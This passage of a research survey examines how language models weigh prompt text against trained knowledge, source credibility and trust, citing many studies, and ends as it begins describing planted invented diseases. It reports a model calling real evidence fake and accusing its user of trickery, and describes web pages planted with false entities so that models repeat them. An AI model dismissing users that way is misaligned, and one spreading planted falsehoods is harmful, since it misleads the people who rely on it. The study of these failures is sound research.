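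Search can also make a model less likely to abstain. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with and without a Wikipedia search tool. On answerable questions, search raised average accuracy from 55.5% to 68.8%. On questions with a false premise, such as how many eggs tigers lay, it lowered the average rate of correct abstention from 69.6% to 60.7%. Much of this drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 83.4% to 33.7%. Without it, the average fell by less than four points, and two of the other eight models improved slightly. So search did modest harm to capable models, but it did not solve the problem for them either.

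The search results make a large difference. Xie and colleagues found that models abstained more often when the results contained direct evidence against the premise. Such evidence is easy to find for tigers, because many pages explain that they bear live young. No page explains that the Dock Hill miners' strike never happened, so a model has to treat the lack of a match as evidence. This is harder if the search tool always returns the nearest passages. For example, a search for Oskar's town of Veyle would probably return pages about the French river. If somebody has planted a false page about an invented thing, the search will return an exact match.

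Search also does not remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that when a search fails to produce a confident answer, ordinary grading still gives a guess a better expected score than "I don't know".

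## How much a model believes the text over what it learned in training

A web search may return a page that contradicts what the model has stored about a familiar entity. The model can then give up a true fact because the page disputes it, or repeat an outdated one from its training.

### Persuasion and susceptibility

*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson et al., 2024) proposes two measures of how much a text influences a model's answers. Both use the probabilities the model gives to all possible answers, so they can detect a shift too small to change the answer it produces.

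The persuasion score describes a single context c, placed before a fixed question about an entity e:

> persuasion(c, e) = Σ p(a | c, e) × log [p(a | c, e) ÷ p(a | e)]

The sum covers every possible answer a. The term p(a | c, e) is the probability of that answer after the model reads c, and p(a | e) is the average of this probability over all contexts in the test. A context scores zero if it leaves every answer at its average probability.

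The susceptibility score describes the entity. It is the average persuasion score of all the contexts, weighted by how likely each one is:

> susceptibility(e) = Σ p(c) × persuasion(c, e) = H(A | e) − H(A | C, e)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the answer is certain and one bit when two answers are equally likely. Susceptibility is the amount by which knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the model's answer. It is zero if the model gives the same answers with the same probabilities in every context, and highest if the context determines the answer. Du and colleagues use natural logarithms, but bits are easier to follow in an example.

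Suppose a user asks whether Oskar Pell lives in Veyle, after one of two equally likely texts. One states that he does and the other that he doesn't. The same user also asks whether Paris is the capital of France, again after a text that confirms it or one that denies it. A model might respond like this:

| | Oskar in Veyle | Paris, capital of France |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of "yes" after the confirming text | 95% | 98% |
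| Chance of "yes" after the denying text | 5% | 80% |
| Average of the two | 50% | 89% |
| Uncertainty of that average | 1.00 bit | 0.50 bits |
| Average uncertainty once the text is known | 0.29 bits | 0.43 bits |
| Susceptibility | 0.71 bits | 0.07 bits |

The text almost determines the model's answer about Oskar but hardly affects its answer about Paris. For Paris, the confirming text has a persuasion score of 0.09 bits and the other text has 0.05. Both move the probability nine points from the average, but the confirming text scores higher because going from 89% to 98% removes most of the remaining doubt.

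These scores measure how much a text influences a model's answer, not whether the model agrees with the text. A model that always answered the opposite of what it read would also have high susceptibility. Du and colleagues compared contexts that got a model to repeat their answer with contexts that left its original answer in place. On open questions, such as "What is the capital of Slovenia?", the contexts whose answer the model repeated had significantly higher persuasion scores for 59% of topics. On yes-or-no questions, this was true for only 34% of topics, so the score is a poor guide to whether the model accepted the text's answer to those questions.

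### Real names and invented ones

Du and colleagues tested whether a model's answers about familiar entities are less susceptible to the text it is given. They took 122 kinds of fact, such as a place's official language, from a large database. For each kind, they collected 50 real entities, such as the singer Adele, and had GPT-4 invent 50 more, such as "Udo König". They dropped invented names that turned up in the training data. They wrote 600 short contexts for each kind of fact. A third stated an answer plainly, a third added a word such as "Definitely", and a third denied the answer.

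In the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, answers about real entities were significantly less susceptible to the text than answers about invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds of fact on open questions, and for 61 on yes-or-no questions. The gap was generally wider in larger models. The smallest model, with 70 million parameters, showed no significant gap, perhaps because it had stored too little about the real entities.

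The researchers also counted how often each real entity appeared near its correct answer in the training data. These counts correlated only weakly with susceptibility (−0.23), but the highest susceptibility scores fell steadily as the counts rose. Scores for rare entities ranged from very low to very high, while very common entities seldom had high scores. Familiarity seems to limit how much a text can influence a model's answer.

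The result is harder to apply to somebody like Oskar because the test doesn't isolate how readily a model accepts a direct statement about an invented person. Only six of the 600 contexts mention any given entity, so an entity's susceptibility score is mostly an average over sentences about something else. A high score for an invented name may partly reflect irrelevant text disturbing the model's answer, rather than the model believing what it reads about that name. Still, contexts that named the entity were significantly more persuasive for at least 95% of topics on open questions.

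The word "definitely" made a context more persuasive on most yes-or-no questions but on few open ones. Du and colleagues suspect that "definitely" makes "yes" more likely as the next word because the two words are associated. If so, the model is not treating the emphasis as a sign that the writer is sure.

### Copying against recall

The low score for Paris reflects competition between two processes in the network. Attention can copy an answer from the text, while other processing retrieves the one learned in training, and each makes its answer more likely to be the next word.

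In 2023, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick studied how GPT-2 and Pythia models choose between a fact learned in training and a conflicting statement in the prompt. Their prompts stated a false capital, such as London for Poland, and then asked for the capital. Some attention heads raised the probability of the learned answer, while others raised the probability of the prompt's answer. Scaling the output of a single head made a model give the prompt's answer up to 88% of the time. In 2024, Ortu and colleagues traced the same competition through the layers with prompts such as "iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". In the late layers, a few heads attended to the false word "Google" and lowered its probability. When the model gave the true answer, it was mainly because these heads suppressed the false one, not because other heads promoted the true one.

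An outside adjustment can also tip the balance. When Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, gave the early model LLaMA a document listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, it still answered that Argentina had won two. Their remedy runs the model with and without the document and adjusts the score of each possible next token:

> adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with the document − α × score without it

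The number α sets the strength of the adjustment. With α at 1 and some made-up scores, it works like this:

| Answer | With the document | Without it | Adjusted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Three | 3 | 1 | 5 |

"Two" scores higher than "three" even with the document. But the document adds two points to the score for "three" and none to the score for "two", and the adjustment gives extra weight to that gain.

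Shi and colleagues tested the method on questions whose supporting document had a random name in place of the correct answer. LLaMA-30B gave the document's answer 9.6% of the time without the method and 37.7% with it. Stored knowledge can't explain all of the initial failures, because the model was also bad at finding answers in a text. It was right only 23.8% of the time with the original documents, where nothing conflicted. The instruction-trained model FLAN-T5 XXL followed the altered documents 73.0% of the time without the method, although its training had included the original questions. In the OPT family, the method helped larger models more on altered documents, which suggests that they relied more on stored knowledge.

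Without the passage, the model gives every town much the same score for Oskar, so subtracting that score hardly changes the order and "Veyle" stays first. The model has no stored fact about Oskar to compete with the passage, so no attention head can promote a remembered town, and the model should readily copy the town from the passage. This would explain why models tend to be more susceptible to context about invented names, although the experiments on competing heads used facts that the models knew.

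Copying can still fail if the model binds the town to the wrong person, or if a familiar word, such as the name of the river Veyle, triggers a competing association from training. Unfamiliar names may also make a long context harder to use, as in Lampinen and colleagues' test with nonsense names.

### A hundred statements about places that do not exist

Accepting a text about an invented town should not change how a model judges facts about a real one. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* tests this with a method called P-StaT. The researchers first asked a model whether a true statement, such as that the city of Surat is in India, was true, false or neither. They then asked again after giving the model 100 statements presented as true, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". Neither place exists, and the sentence is unrelated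 to Surat.

The retraction rate is the share of initially accepted true statements that a model later stopped rating true. The latest version of the study tests 21 open models, with about 3 to 72 billion parameters, on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. The retraction rate after invented statements was often above 50%.

Another condition used statements from fiction that models have probably read about, such as that Bikini Bottom, the home of SpongeBob, is in the Pacific Ocean. Pooled counts from the study's first version, which covered fewer models, give the following percentages:

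| | Cities | Medicines | Words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True statements accepted with no context | 61% | 41% | 40% |
| Of those, withdrawn after invented statements | 59% | 66% | 53% |
| Of those, withdrawn after familiar fiction | 43% | 60% | 45% |
| True statements accepted after invented statements | 31% | 22% | 36% |
| True statements accepted after familiar fiction | 47% | 34% | 38% |

Invented statements did more damage than fiction in all three subjects, but fiction also did substantial damage. The retraction rate overstates the damage in some cases, because models also accepted some true statements they had previously rejected. For words, they withdrew more than half of what they had accepted, yet the total share they accepted fell only from 40% to 36%. Much of this change looks like unstable guessing about words the models barely knew. For cities, the total fell by half, which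 is much harder to explain as guessing.

The length of the list is not the main cause of the retractions. As a control, the researchers used 100 true statements from the other two subjects, so a question about a city followed facts about medicines and words. The invented statements often caused more retractions than this control, though not for every model. The conditions also stayed in largely the same order with contexts of 20 or 50 statements, and when the comparison began from a list of true statements instead of an empty context.

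The researchers generated one set of invented names from the letter patterns of the real statements and another from those of the fiction. Both sets disrupted the models. Unusual spelling can't explain why the first set disrupted them more than the fiction did, because its letter patterns were closer to those of the real statements than the fiction's were.

The study also measured familiarity more directly, using the probability that each model gave to the important words in a statement. For cities, Llama 3.3 70B gave these words an average probability of 0.248 in true statements, 0.182 in fiction and 0.021 in invented statements. For medicines, the average for fiction was only 0.064, much closer to the 0.034 for invented statements. Fictional medicines were also nearly as disruptive as invented ones, as one would expect if familiarity matters, but three subjects are too few to establish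 a trend.

The study counts "neither true nor false" as a retraction, but a model may give that answer for another reason. After reading 100 sentences about Norminsk and places like it, the model could reasonably infer that the quiz is about an imaginary world. It might then answer "neither true nor false" about Surat as well, without treating Surat's location as doubtful. Reporting "false" and "neither" separately would help distinguish these cases.

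The researchers also examined internal activity and found much smaller changes. They trained a classifier to separate true statements from others using a model's activations, then retrained it with the invented statements labelled as true. In the paper's latest version, less than 5% of the true statements were no longer classified as true after retraining, compared with 32.7% for words in the first version. For cities, fiction caused more losses than invented statements. But the experiment only relabels the classifier's training data and never puts the invented statements in the model's prompt, so it can't show how a model's activations change when they are there.

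The statements that models withdrew often involved technical terms, ambiguous place names, treatments that were almost right, or rare words such as "ptomaine". Du and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since a text should most easily disturb the facts that a model has stored least firmly.

### Corrections nobody asked for

Models can also give a text too little weight. If a student's essay calls Confucius an American philosopher and a teacher asks a model to summarize it, the summary should include the mistake or point it out. A model that writes "Chinese" without comment is right about Confucius but misreports the essay. *Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a harmful factuality hallucination.

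They took 1,000 passages based on Wikipedia, replaced some of the names with plausible wrong ones, and asked eight models to summarise, rephrase or answer questions about the altered passages. They counted an output as a harmful correction if it contained the original name but not the wrong one. Outputs with both names or neither went into separate categories.

In summaries, GPT-4o restored the original name in 5.35% of cases. The rate was 11.81% for names in the first quarter of a passage, 2.35% in the middle half and 0.97% in the last quarter. Li and colleagues suggest that models may attend more to the opening, or that Wikipedia articles put their most important information there. Summaries also leave out many later names, so the model has fewer chances to restore the originals. The overall rate counts these omitted names, so it understates how often the model restores the original when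 the summary does mention a name.

Larger models generally made more of these corrections. GPT-4o's rate was about twice that of GPT-4o-mini, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's rate was about twice that of a 1-billion-parameter one. A model can restore only facts it learned in training, so some increase with size is expected. Telling the models to use only the given text, and not their "interior knowledge", roughly halved the rate for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. This suggests that these models could follow the source but didn't always treat doing so as part of the task.

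A model can't use stored facts about Oskar Pell to correct a passage about him, because it has none. It could still make a similar mistake if it takes an unfamiliar name for a misspelling of a familiar one, as some models did in PhantomBench. A summary that changed the town of Veyle into the river Veyle would follow the same pattern, though Li and colleagues tested only real names.

### Real events that a model takes for inventions

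A model can judge a true statement about an event after its knowledge cutoff to be false because it conflicts with what the model learned in training. In January 2026, for example, ChatGPT denied that the United States had captured Nicolás Maduro. In November 2025, Andrej Karpathy reported that Google's Gemini 3 had denied that the year was 2025. When he showed it articles and images from that year, it replied that they were fakes and accused him of trying to trick it. He then noticed that he had left the search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model searched the web and accepted the date.

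These anecdotes don't show how often models behave this way, but they show why a model can find an event after its cutoff harder to accept than an invented person. The weights contain much about Maduro as president and about a world in which 2025 has not yet arrived, and this information conflicts with the text. In Karpathy's case, the model already doubted his claim, and each further piece of evidence also came from him, whereas the search results came from elsewhere.

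A model with an accurate estimate of its own knowledge cutoff could allow for later events, but models often get this date wrong. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) estimated the real cutoffs of many models by finding the date at which each model's accuracy dropped sharply on 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025. Nobody could have answered these questions reliably before the events happened. For example, one question was about who was shot outside a New York hotel on a given day.

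| Model | Cutoff the model gave | Cutoff the developer gave | Measured drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok-4 | November 2023 | November 2024 | Late 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | September 2021 | July 2024 | September 2023 |

Grok-4 put its own cutoff about a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B put its own about two years too early. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that GPT-OSS-120B's training may have made it overcautious about its knowledge, or that it is bad at assessing itself. Some models also have more than one knowledge boundary. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy, for example, dropped in February 2023 and again in December 2024.

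Models also differed widely in how often they declined to answer questions about events after their last measured boundary. The prompt instructed them to reply "I don't know" if they lacked the answer. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of these questions, Grok-4 77%, GPT-OSS-120B 32% and the small model Gemma 3 4B 13%. GPT-OSS-120B gave a cutoff years too early but still tried to answer most questions about events after its real cutoff, so a model's stated cutoff is evidently a poor guide to how it will treat recent events.

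Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* that telling a model today's date is only a superficial fix. They measured the year a model assumes both by asking for it directly and by having the model continue phrases such as "In 1960 there" to find the first year at which "is" or "will" became more likely than "was". In 13 base models, the year implied by verb tense was on average within 0.85 years of the end of the training data.

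In a follow-up test, the instructions at the start of the prompt included a sentence such as "The current year is 2041", with 351 different years tried. A small OLMo 2 model trained to use such a sentence stated the given year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. When told that it was 2041, for example, the model gave the year as 2041 but switched from past to present or future tense at 2024. Some larger models did better. Qwen3.5-27B always stated the given year, and its verb tenses matched it in 53.3% of cases, the highest share of any model tested. Larger size didn't guarantee matching tenses, since Qwen3.5-9B also always stated the given year but matched it in its verb tenses only 1.1% of the time.

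Verb tense and the stated year seem to depend on different processes. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, a single direction in the activations at the year's last token carried information about tense through many layers. Replacing that information with the information from a different year changed the verb, much as the same kind of replacement works for a stored fact about a person. The stated year had no such consistent location. Van Adrichem and colleagues also edited the weights of their small model. Edits aimed at verb tense moved the year implied by the tense to within six years of the target in all eight cases but left the stated year almost unchanged.

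Mismatched years could plausibly make a model more likely to reject real news, since a model can repeat the date it was told and still process a report about the past year as though it described the future. The experiment did not test this. The paper cites Karpathy's experience as an example of the harm a misjudged cutoff can do. A useful follow-up would test whether models whose verb tenses follow the stated date are also more willing to accept recent events.

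### How much deference is right

How much a model should defer to the text depends on how likely the text and the model's training are each to be wrong. A model that always followed the text would have avoided the mistake about Argentina, but it would also accept a text's claim that Lyon is the capital of France. A model that always followed its training would reject that claim, but it would also reject correct information about anything that changed after its cutoff.

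A simple calculation shows how. Let t be the share of such statements that the text gets right, and m the share of such facts that the model remembers correctly. If the two disagree, exactly one of them is right, and their errors are independent, then:

> chance that the text is right = t(1 − m) ÷ [t(1 − m) + m(1 − t)]

If a text is right 95% of the time and the model's memory is right 99% of the time, the text has only a 16% chance of being right when they disagree. If the memory is right 80% of the time, the chance rises to 83%. The model has no memory of Oskar Pell to compare with the text, so the chance is 95%. When a name is unfamiliar, the model has reason to rely on the text because it has nothing better, but this doesn't make the text more reliable.

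The value of m depends on the kind of fact as well as on how well the model learned it. Office holders, prices, medical guidance and the number of World Cups a country has won can all change after the training cutoff, but a dead author's date of birth doesn't. When Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood called for action, it applied older American thresholds without saying they might be out of date, although a European Union limit from February 2024 was stricter. A newer document on that subject should outweigh the model's memory, however well the model learned the older figure.

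The value of t depends on who is speaking, whether somebody planted the statement to deceive, and whether the text is relevant to the question. A passage about Norminsk is irrelevant to a question about Surat, so a model that follows the passage closely when asked about Oskar should still ignore it when asked about Surat.

How much a model should rely on the text also depends on the task. If a user asks what an essay says about Confucius, the model should report what the essay says even where it is wrong, and can note any error it notices separately. If the user asks where Confucius came from, the essay is only one piece of evidence. Li and colleagues' instruction to use only the given text suits the first question but would make the answer to the second worse.

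A model needs good estimates of t and m to apply the calculation well, but its estimates of its own reliability are often poor. These estimates are likely to be worst for facts that have changed since the training cutoff, because the model may have learned the old version perfectly and have no internal sign that the fact has changed.

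## Whom a model believes about something it cannot check

Suppose a user gives a model two documents about Oskar Pell. The Veyle town registry gives his year of birth as 1958, and a stranger's social media post gives 1961. Nothing in the model's weights favours either year. However susceptible the model is to context, it still has to choose between two texts, and the main difference between them is who wrote them. It could use three kinds of information about a source:

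- **The label** is the source's name or type, such as "town registry".
- **The record** is how often the source has been right before.
- **The fit** is how well the claim matches what the source is likely to know. A registry should know when Oskar was born, but not whether he repairs clocks well.

Children also have to decide whom to believe when adults disagree about something the children haven't encountered before. Psychologists call it selective trust when a child believes some informants more than others, for example because of their past accuracy.

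### How children choose between two speakers

In 2004 Koenig, Clément and Harris introduced three- and four-year-olds to two speakers, one who named familiar objects correctly and one who named them wrongly. The speakers then gave different names ("mido" and "toma", for example) to an object the children didn't know. According to the abstract of their paper, *Trust in Testimony*, children who could consistently identify the reliable or unreliable speaker then trusted the accurate one, while the other children chose indiscriminately. *The role of speaker accuracy and mutual exclusivity* later summarized the result without this condition, reporting that children in general chose the accurate speaker's name.

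Few people are always right or always wrong, so *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants* (Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues, 2007) compared speakers who made different numbers of mistakes. Twenty three-year-olds and 20 four-year-olds watched films in which two women named four familiar objects, then gave conflicting made-up names to four unfamiliar ones, such as a part from a toilet. The table shows how often the children accepted the more accurate woman's made-up name. Guessing would give 50%.

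| Familiar objects each woman named correctly | Three-year-olds | Four-year-olds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% against 0% | 67% | 88% |
| 100% against 25% | 68% | 80% |
| 75% against 0% | 50% | 80% |

Pasquini and colleagues conclude that three-year-olds distrust anyone who has made a single mistake, while four-year-olds compare how often each person is wrong. In a second experiment, four-year-olds accepted more names from a woman who was 75% accurate than from one who was 25% accurate, but three-year-olds again showed no clear preference. The rule for three-year-olds is uncertain because the difference between 50% and 67% comes from 20 children, and the main analysis found no significant difference between the three conditions.

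Koenig and Jaswal (2011), in *Characterizing Children’s Expectations About Expertise and Incompetence*, tested whether children extend trust from one subject to another. They told three- and four-year-olds that one woman was an animal doctor who knew more about dogs than the other woman did. Children who remembered which woman was the expert preferred her 64% of the time for the names of dogs, but only 44% of the time for unfamiliar objects, which is no better than chance. Other children heard one woman call dogs cats and the other make bland remarks such as "That's a nice one." They preferred the bland speaker 65% of the time for dogs and 67% for objects. Each figure comes from only 12 to 14 children, but they preferred the expert only for dogs, whereas they avoided the incompetent speaker for objects too. Hermes et al. (2018) also interpret the result as showing that, outside a speaker's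 own subject, children avoid incompetent people but don't seek out experts.

Children use other cues when a speaker has no track record. In *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro (2026) tested 225 children aged 4 to 11. One speaker made empty statements such as "a dibleur is a dibleur", and the other informative ones such as "a dibleur is a bird". Even four-year-olds preferred the informative speaker, unless her claims were clearly wrong. This preference is usually sensible, but it would favour somebody who confidently makes things up.

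Selective trust may not require judging the speaker. *Knowing How You Know* reports that two- and three-year-olds learned new words from an accurate speaker but not from an inaccurate one, and points out that the children may simply have ignored what the inaccurate speaker said. The same caution applies to models, since a model can favour one source without estimating how reliable it is.

### What a source's label is worth

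The test closest to Oskar's two birth years is Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?* They gave 13 open models pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings and other entities. The two tables differed in one attribute, such as a date of birth, and came from different invented sources. The researchers measured how much the sources changed the probability of an answer A:

> source preference = P(A, with sources named) − P(A, with no sources named)

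If a model gives 1958 a probability of 50% without the sources and 70% with them, its preference for the registry over the stranger is 0.20. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users, and the overall ranking put government first. Models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. Since the sources were invented, the models must have applied something they had learned about registries and newspapers in general.

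This ranking is reasonable for a date of birth. But models could switch to the less credible source if the prompt repeated its claim, even though repetition does not make a claim more likely to be true. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", most models still usually picked one of the two answers.

Labels for real sources also have strong effects. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models news stories, research papers and products that had the same content but different named sources. Several models consistently favoured certain names, and telling them to ignore the source had little effect. The form of the name also mattered. GPT-4.1-Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when it was labelled with its name, but 53% when it was labelled with its X handle. Labels are also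 easy to fake, for instance by presenting something made up as a research paper.

A label should affect a model's answer only as far as it indicates reliability. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested this with a benchmark called Learn2Discern:

1. They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, such as what percentage of Americans saw God as a judge in 1973.
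2. They told the model that a particular news site gave a certain answer. This was the true figure multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3.
3. They asked again and measured how far the model's answer had moved.

The researchers ran nearly 670,000 trials on 13 models, using 132 real news sites with published reliability ratings. The size of the change had a correlation of only 0.03 with a site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. These figures pool questions with very different units, which could hide an effect. But when the researchers compared trials on the same question, models moved further for the more reliable site only 51 to 52% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Larger and newer models did no better on this measure.

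A model could fail in this way because it misjudges which sites are reliable, or because it judges them correctly but doesn't use that judgement. To separate these explanations, Ashkinaze and colleagues had models rate each site before answering again. The models' ratings correlated at 0.41 with the published ones, so the models knew something about the sites but made many mistakes. The size of the change in their answers correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, so they used their judgement only in part. The second correlation may overstate how much they used it, because they rated each site after reading the claim, and an implausible figure could have lowered both the rating and the change in the answer.

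These results fit the clear ranking that Schuster and colleagues found. Learn2Discern included only news sites, so the models could not use the difference between a newspaper and a stranger. Models seem to respond to a source's type and prominence, but hardly at all to the reliability of the individual source.

A model whose only source is untrustworthy can repeat its claims even when told not to. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), researchers told models to disregard untrustworthy sources and to reply "I don't know" if they had no reliable information. Every model failed more than 35% of the time, and most repeated the untrustworthy information nearly every time. The same models did much better at resolving contradictions between sources, so they could apparently tell good sources from bad ones. Models newer than those tested, which date from 2025 or earlier, may do better.

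### What models do with a record

When two sources look alike, their labels are a poor guide to which one to trust, but their past accuracy can still distinguish them. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models with about 3 billion parameters to answer maths and programming questions with help from two other AI agents. The prompt showed five earlier rounds in which one agent was always right and the other always wrong. In a later test, the researchers reversed the roles, so the agent with the perfect record gave the wrong answer.

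A model that relied on the record should then have done very badly. But when the agents showed their reasoning, Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 81.1% on maths, and on programming it rose from 86.5% to 89.2%. The models had learned to choose between the answers in front of them and mostly ignored the record. That could be sensible if they were checking the reasoning, but they can't have been checking it very well, because accuracy fell below 50% in every case when both agents were wrong.

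Zhou and colleagues got better results by splitting the task into two steps. The model first read only the history and wrote a summary of how reliable each agent was. It then received this summary with the new question and the agents' answers. With no extra training, this raised Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy on programming from 50.0% to 75.7% when the agents gave answers without reasoning. Models in Learn2Discern also gave more weight to reliability when they had to rate the source first.

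### Two river forecasters

A record should matter most when a model has no way to check the claim itself. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, tested this on six models. The prompt describes an invented village, Harrow, where two men, Oren and Teo, answer a yes-or-no question about the river every week. Over 20 weeks, one is right 18 times and the other 10 times. One of them then endorses an explanation of something that has happened in the village. In some prompts the cause is natural, such as a fever that starts in the goat pens. In others it is spiritual, such as a fever sent by spirits from the burial ground. The model rates how likely the claim is to be true from 0 to 100, and Guan calculates:

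> D = rating when the better forecaster endorses the claim − rating when the worse one does

Guessing would produce ten right answers out of 20. If a model took both men's records at face value and initially thought a new river forecast equally likely to be true or false, it would rate the forecast 90 with the better man's support and 50 with the other's, so D would be 40. The village events have no such benchmark because Guan never specifies their true causes. The "resident" columns come from a second version of the test.

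| Model | New forecasts | Natural causes | Spiritual causes | Natural, resident | Spiritual, resident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 | 25.0 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 | 26.2 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 | 25.9 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 | 13.1 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 | 14.8 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 | −0.6 | 4.4 |

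All six models used the record for new forecasts. Five also used it for natural causes, but hardly at all for spiritual ones. Llama barely used it for anything except the weekly forecasts, and did not use it even for other facts about the river.

The small effect on spiritual causes could be a floor effect. The models rated unendorsed spiritual claims between 0 and 7, and if a model is nearly certain that a claim is false, a good river forecaster's endorsement won't change its rating much. Guan therefore had the models answer as lifelong residents of a village where everyone knows that spirits exist. Ratings of unendorsed spiritual claims rose to between 26 and 63, which left plenty of room for the forecaster's record to have an effect.

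The record still had little effect on spiritual claims for Haiku, Sonnet and GPT-5. DeepSeek showed a smaller gap in the same direction. Qwen's gap disappeared, so a floor effect may well explain its original result. The resident version has only eight pairs of claims and one response per prompt, and it changes both the model's role and the facts of the village. A model may have been role-playing a believer instead of inferring what the record implied.

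I find the results for natural causes at least as surprising. The eight events include undersized sheep, a cracked bell and hens that stop laying, which have little to do with skill at reading a river. Yet GPT-5 and DeepSeek gave the record about as much weight on these causes as on the river. Some extra trust is reasonable, since a careful observer of the river may be careful about other things too, but the children in Koenig and Jaswal's study gave the dog expert no extra credit on unfamiliar objects. The models may have been marking down the worse forecaster rather than crediting the better one, much as the children avoided the woman who called dogs cats. D compares the two men only with each other, so it can't show which of them caused the difference.

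### Does the speaker suit the claim?

Khan and colleagues provide the simplest evidence that models' choices depend on how well a source fits the subject. When recommending papers with different journals' names attached, models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health research but 19% for computer vision. They chose the electronics retailer Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. The effect was weaker for news outlets, which cover many subjects.

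Guan found that models can match speakers to claims more strictly than people do. In an earlier study, people in 24 countries rated the credibility of vague New Age statements on a seven-point scale. In Guan's sample of that data, the statements averaged 4.34 when attributed to a scientist and 3.69 when attributed to a spiritual leader. Guan tested the six models both as themselves and in the role of a participant, and in ten of the 12 tests they rated the spiritual leader higher. When Guan rewrote the statements in the language of physics, the models rated the scientist higher in ten of the 12 tests, mostly because the spiritual leader's ratings fell. There were only two statements of each kind, and all four were meaningless.

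In another of Guan's studies, a trusted expert called the explanation for a belief "a mystery". People's confidence fell by 0.61 points for religious beliefs and 1.13 for scientific ones. When models played the same people, confidence fell by between 1.01 and 1.58 points for scientific beliefs but barely changed for religious ones.

Fit also affects how models use a record. In the main version of the Harrow test, the better forecaster sometimes credited his success to a river spirit instead of a measuring post. This reduced D for natural causes by about 5 to 18 points in all six models and did little to raise it for spiritual ones. In the resident version, however, Sonnet's D for spiritual causes was 20.8 when he credited the spirit and 2.0 when he credited the post. Sonnet apparently treated the forecasts as evidence about spirits once he had connected the two.

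The evidence that models track labels is the strongest, since it comes from many models and from both real and invented sources. There is also good evidence that they respond to fit, although a model could match a spiritual leader to spiritual language only because the two often occur together in training text. Models can use a record if the prompt supplies one, but they often neglect it when they have other cues. Most models would probably choose the registry for Oskar's birth year because it is a registry, even without evidence that its records are accurate.

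### Learning during training which source to absorb

So far, the information about each source's reliability has come from the prompt or from what the model already knew. A model can also learn during training which sources to take facts from. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, showed this with markers made of random letters, which had no meaning before training. They mainly used a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters:

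1. They fine-tuned the model on definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is a marker and "xyz" is a new name for Cleopatra. They also included questions and answers about xyz. After one marker, the definitions always agreed with these answers. After another, they never did.
2. They trained the model further on definitions of other new names, using both markers but no questions or answers.
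3. They asked about those names without showing the definitions.

The model answered more accurately about names whose definitions had followed the reliable marker. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it was larger in bigger models. Nothing in the second stage indicated which definitions to believe, so the model must have learned this from how reliable each marker had been in the first stage. When a marker was reliable 95% of the time, the model relied more on the marker than on whether a particular definition agreed with the questions and answers.

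One result doesn't fit the idea that the model had learned to trust the reliable marker. When the researchers asked directly who a new name referred to, the model did better on definitions with a marker it had never seen than on those with the reliable marker. It may have learned mainly to discount the unreliable marker, much as the children avoided incompetent speakers. But that doesn't account for this gap, which reversed when the researchers combined the two stages of training. They say they are unsure how to explain it.

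The experiments used artificial data, and "xyz" was only a new name for someone the model already knew. If the same effect occurs in ordinary training, it could help models absorb more from accurate sources. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that it could also backfire, because an inaccurate source can seem reliable if enough other documents repeat its falsehoods.

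## False entities planted in what a model reads

When a web page gives Lyon as the capital of France, a model can compare that claim with what it learned in training. A page about an invented disease contradicts nothing the model learned, so invented entities are useful to anyone who wants a model to repeat a falsehood. The model may detect that the name is unfamiliar, but the name of a real disease identified after its training would be unfamiliar too.

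A web search may not help either. Once somebody has published pages about the invented disease, those pages may be the only results, since doctors have no reason to write that a disease they have never heard of doesn't exist.

### Bixonimania

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented bixonimania, a condition in which blue light from screens supposedly makes the eyes sore and discolours the eyelids. She told Scientific American (*This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*) that she wanted to show her students how a chatbot could present a loose mention on the web as an established disease. The team published two blog posts, the first in mid-March, and two preprints (papers posted online before peer review), on 26 April and 6 May.

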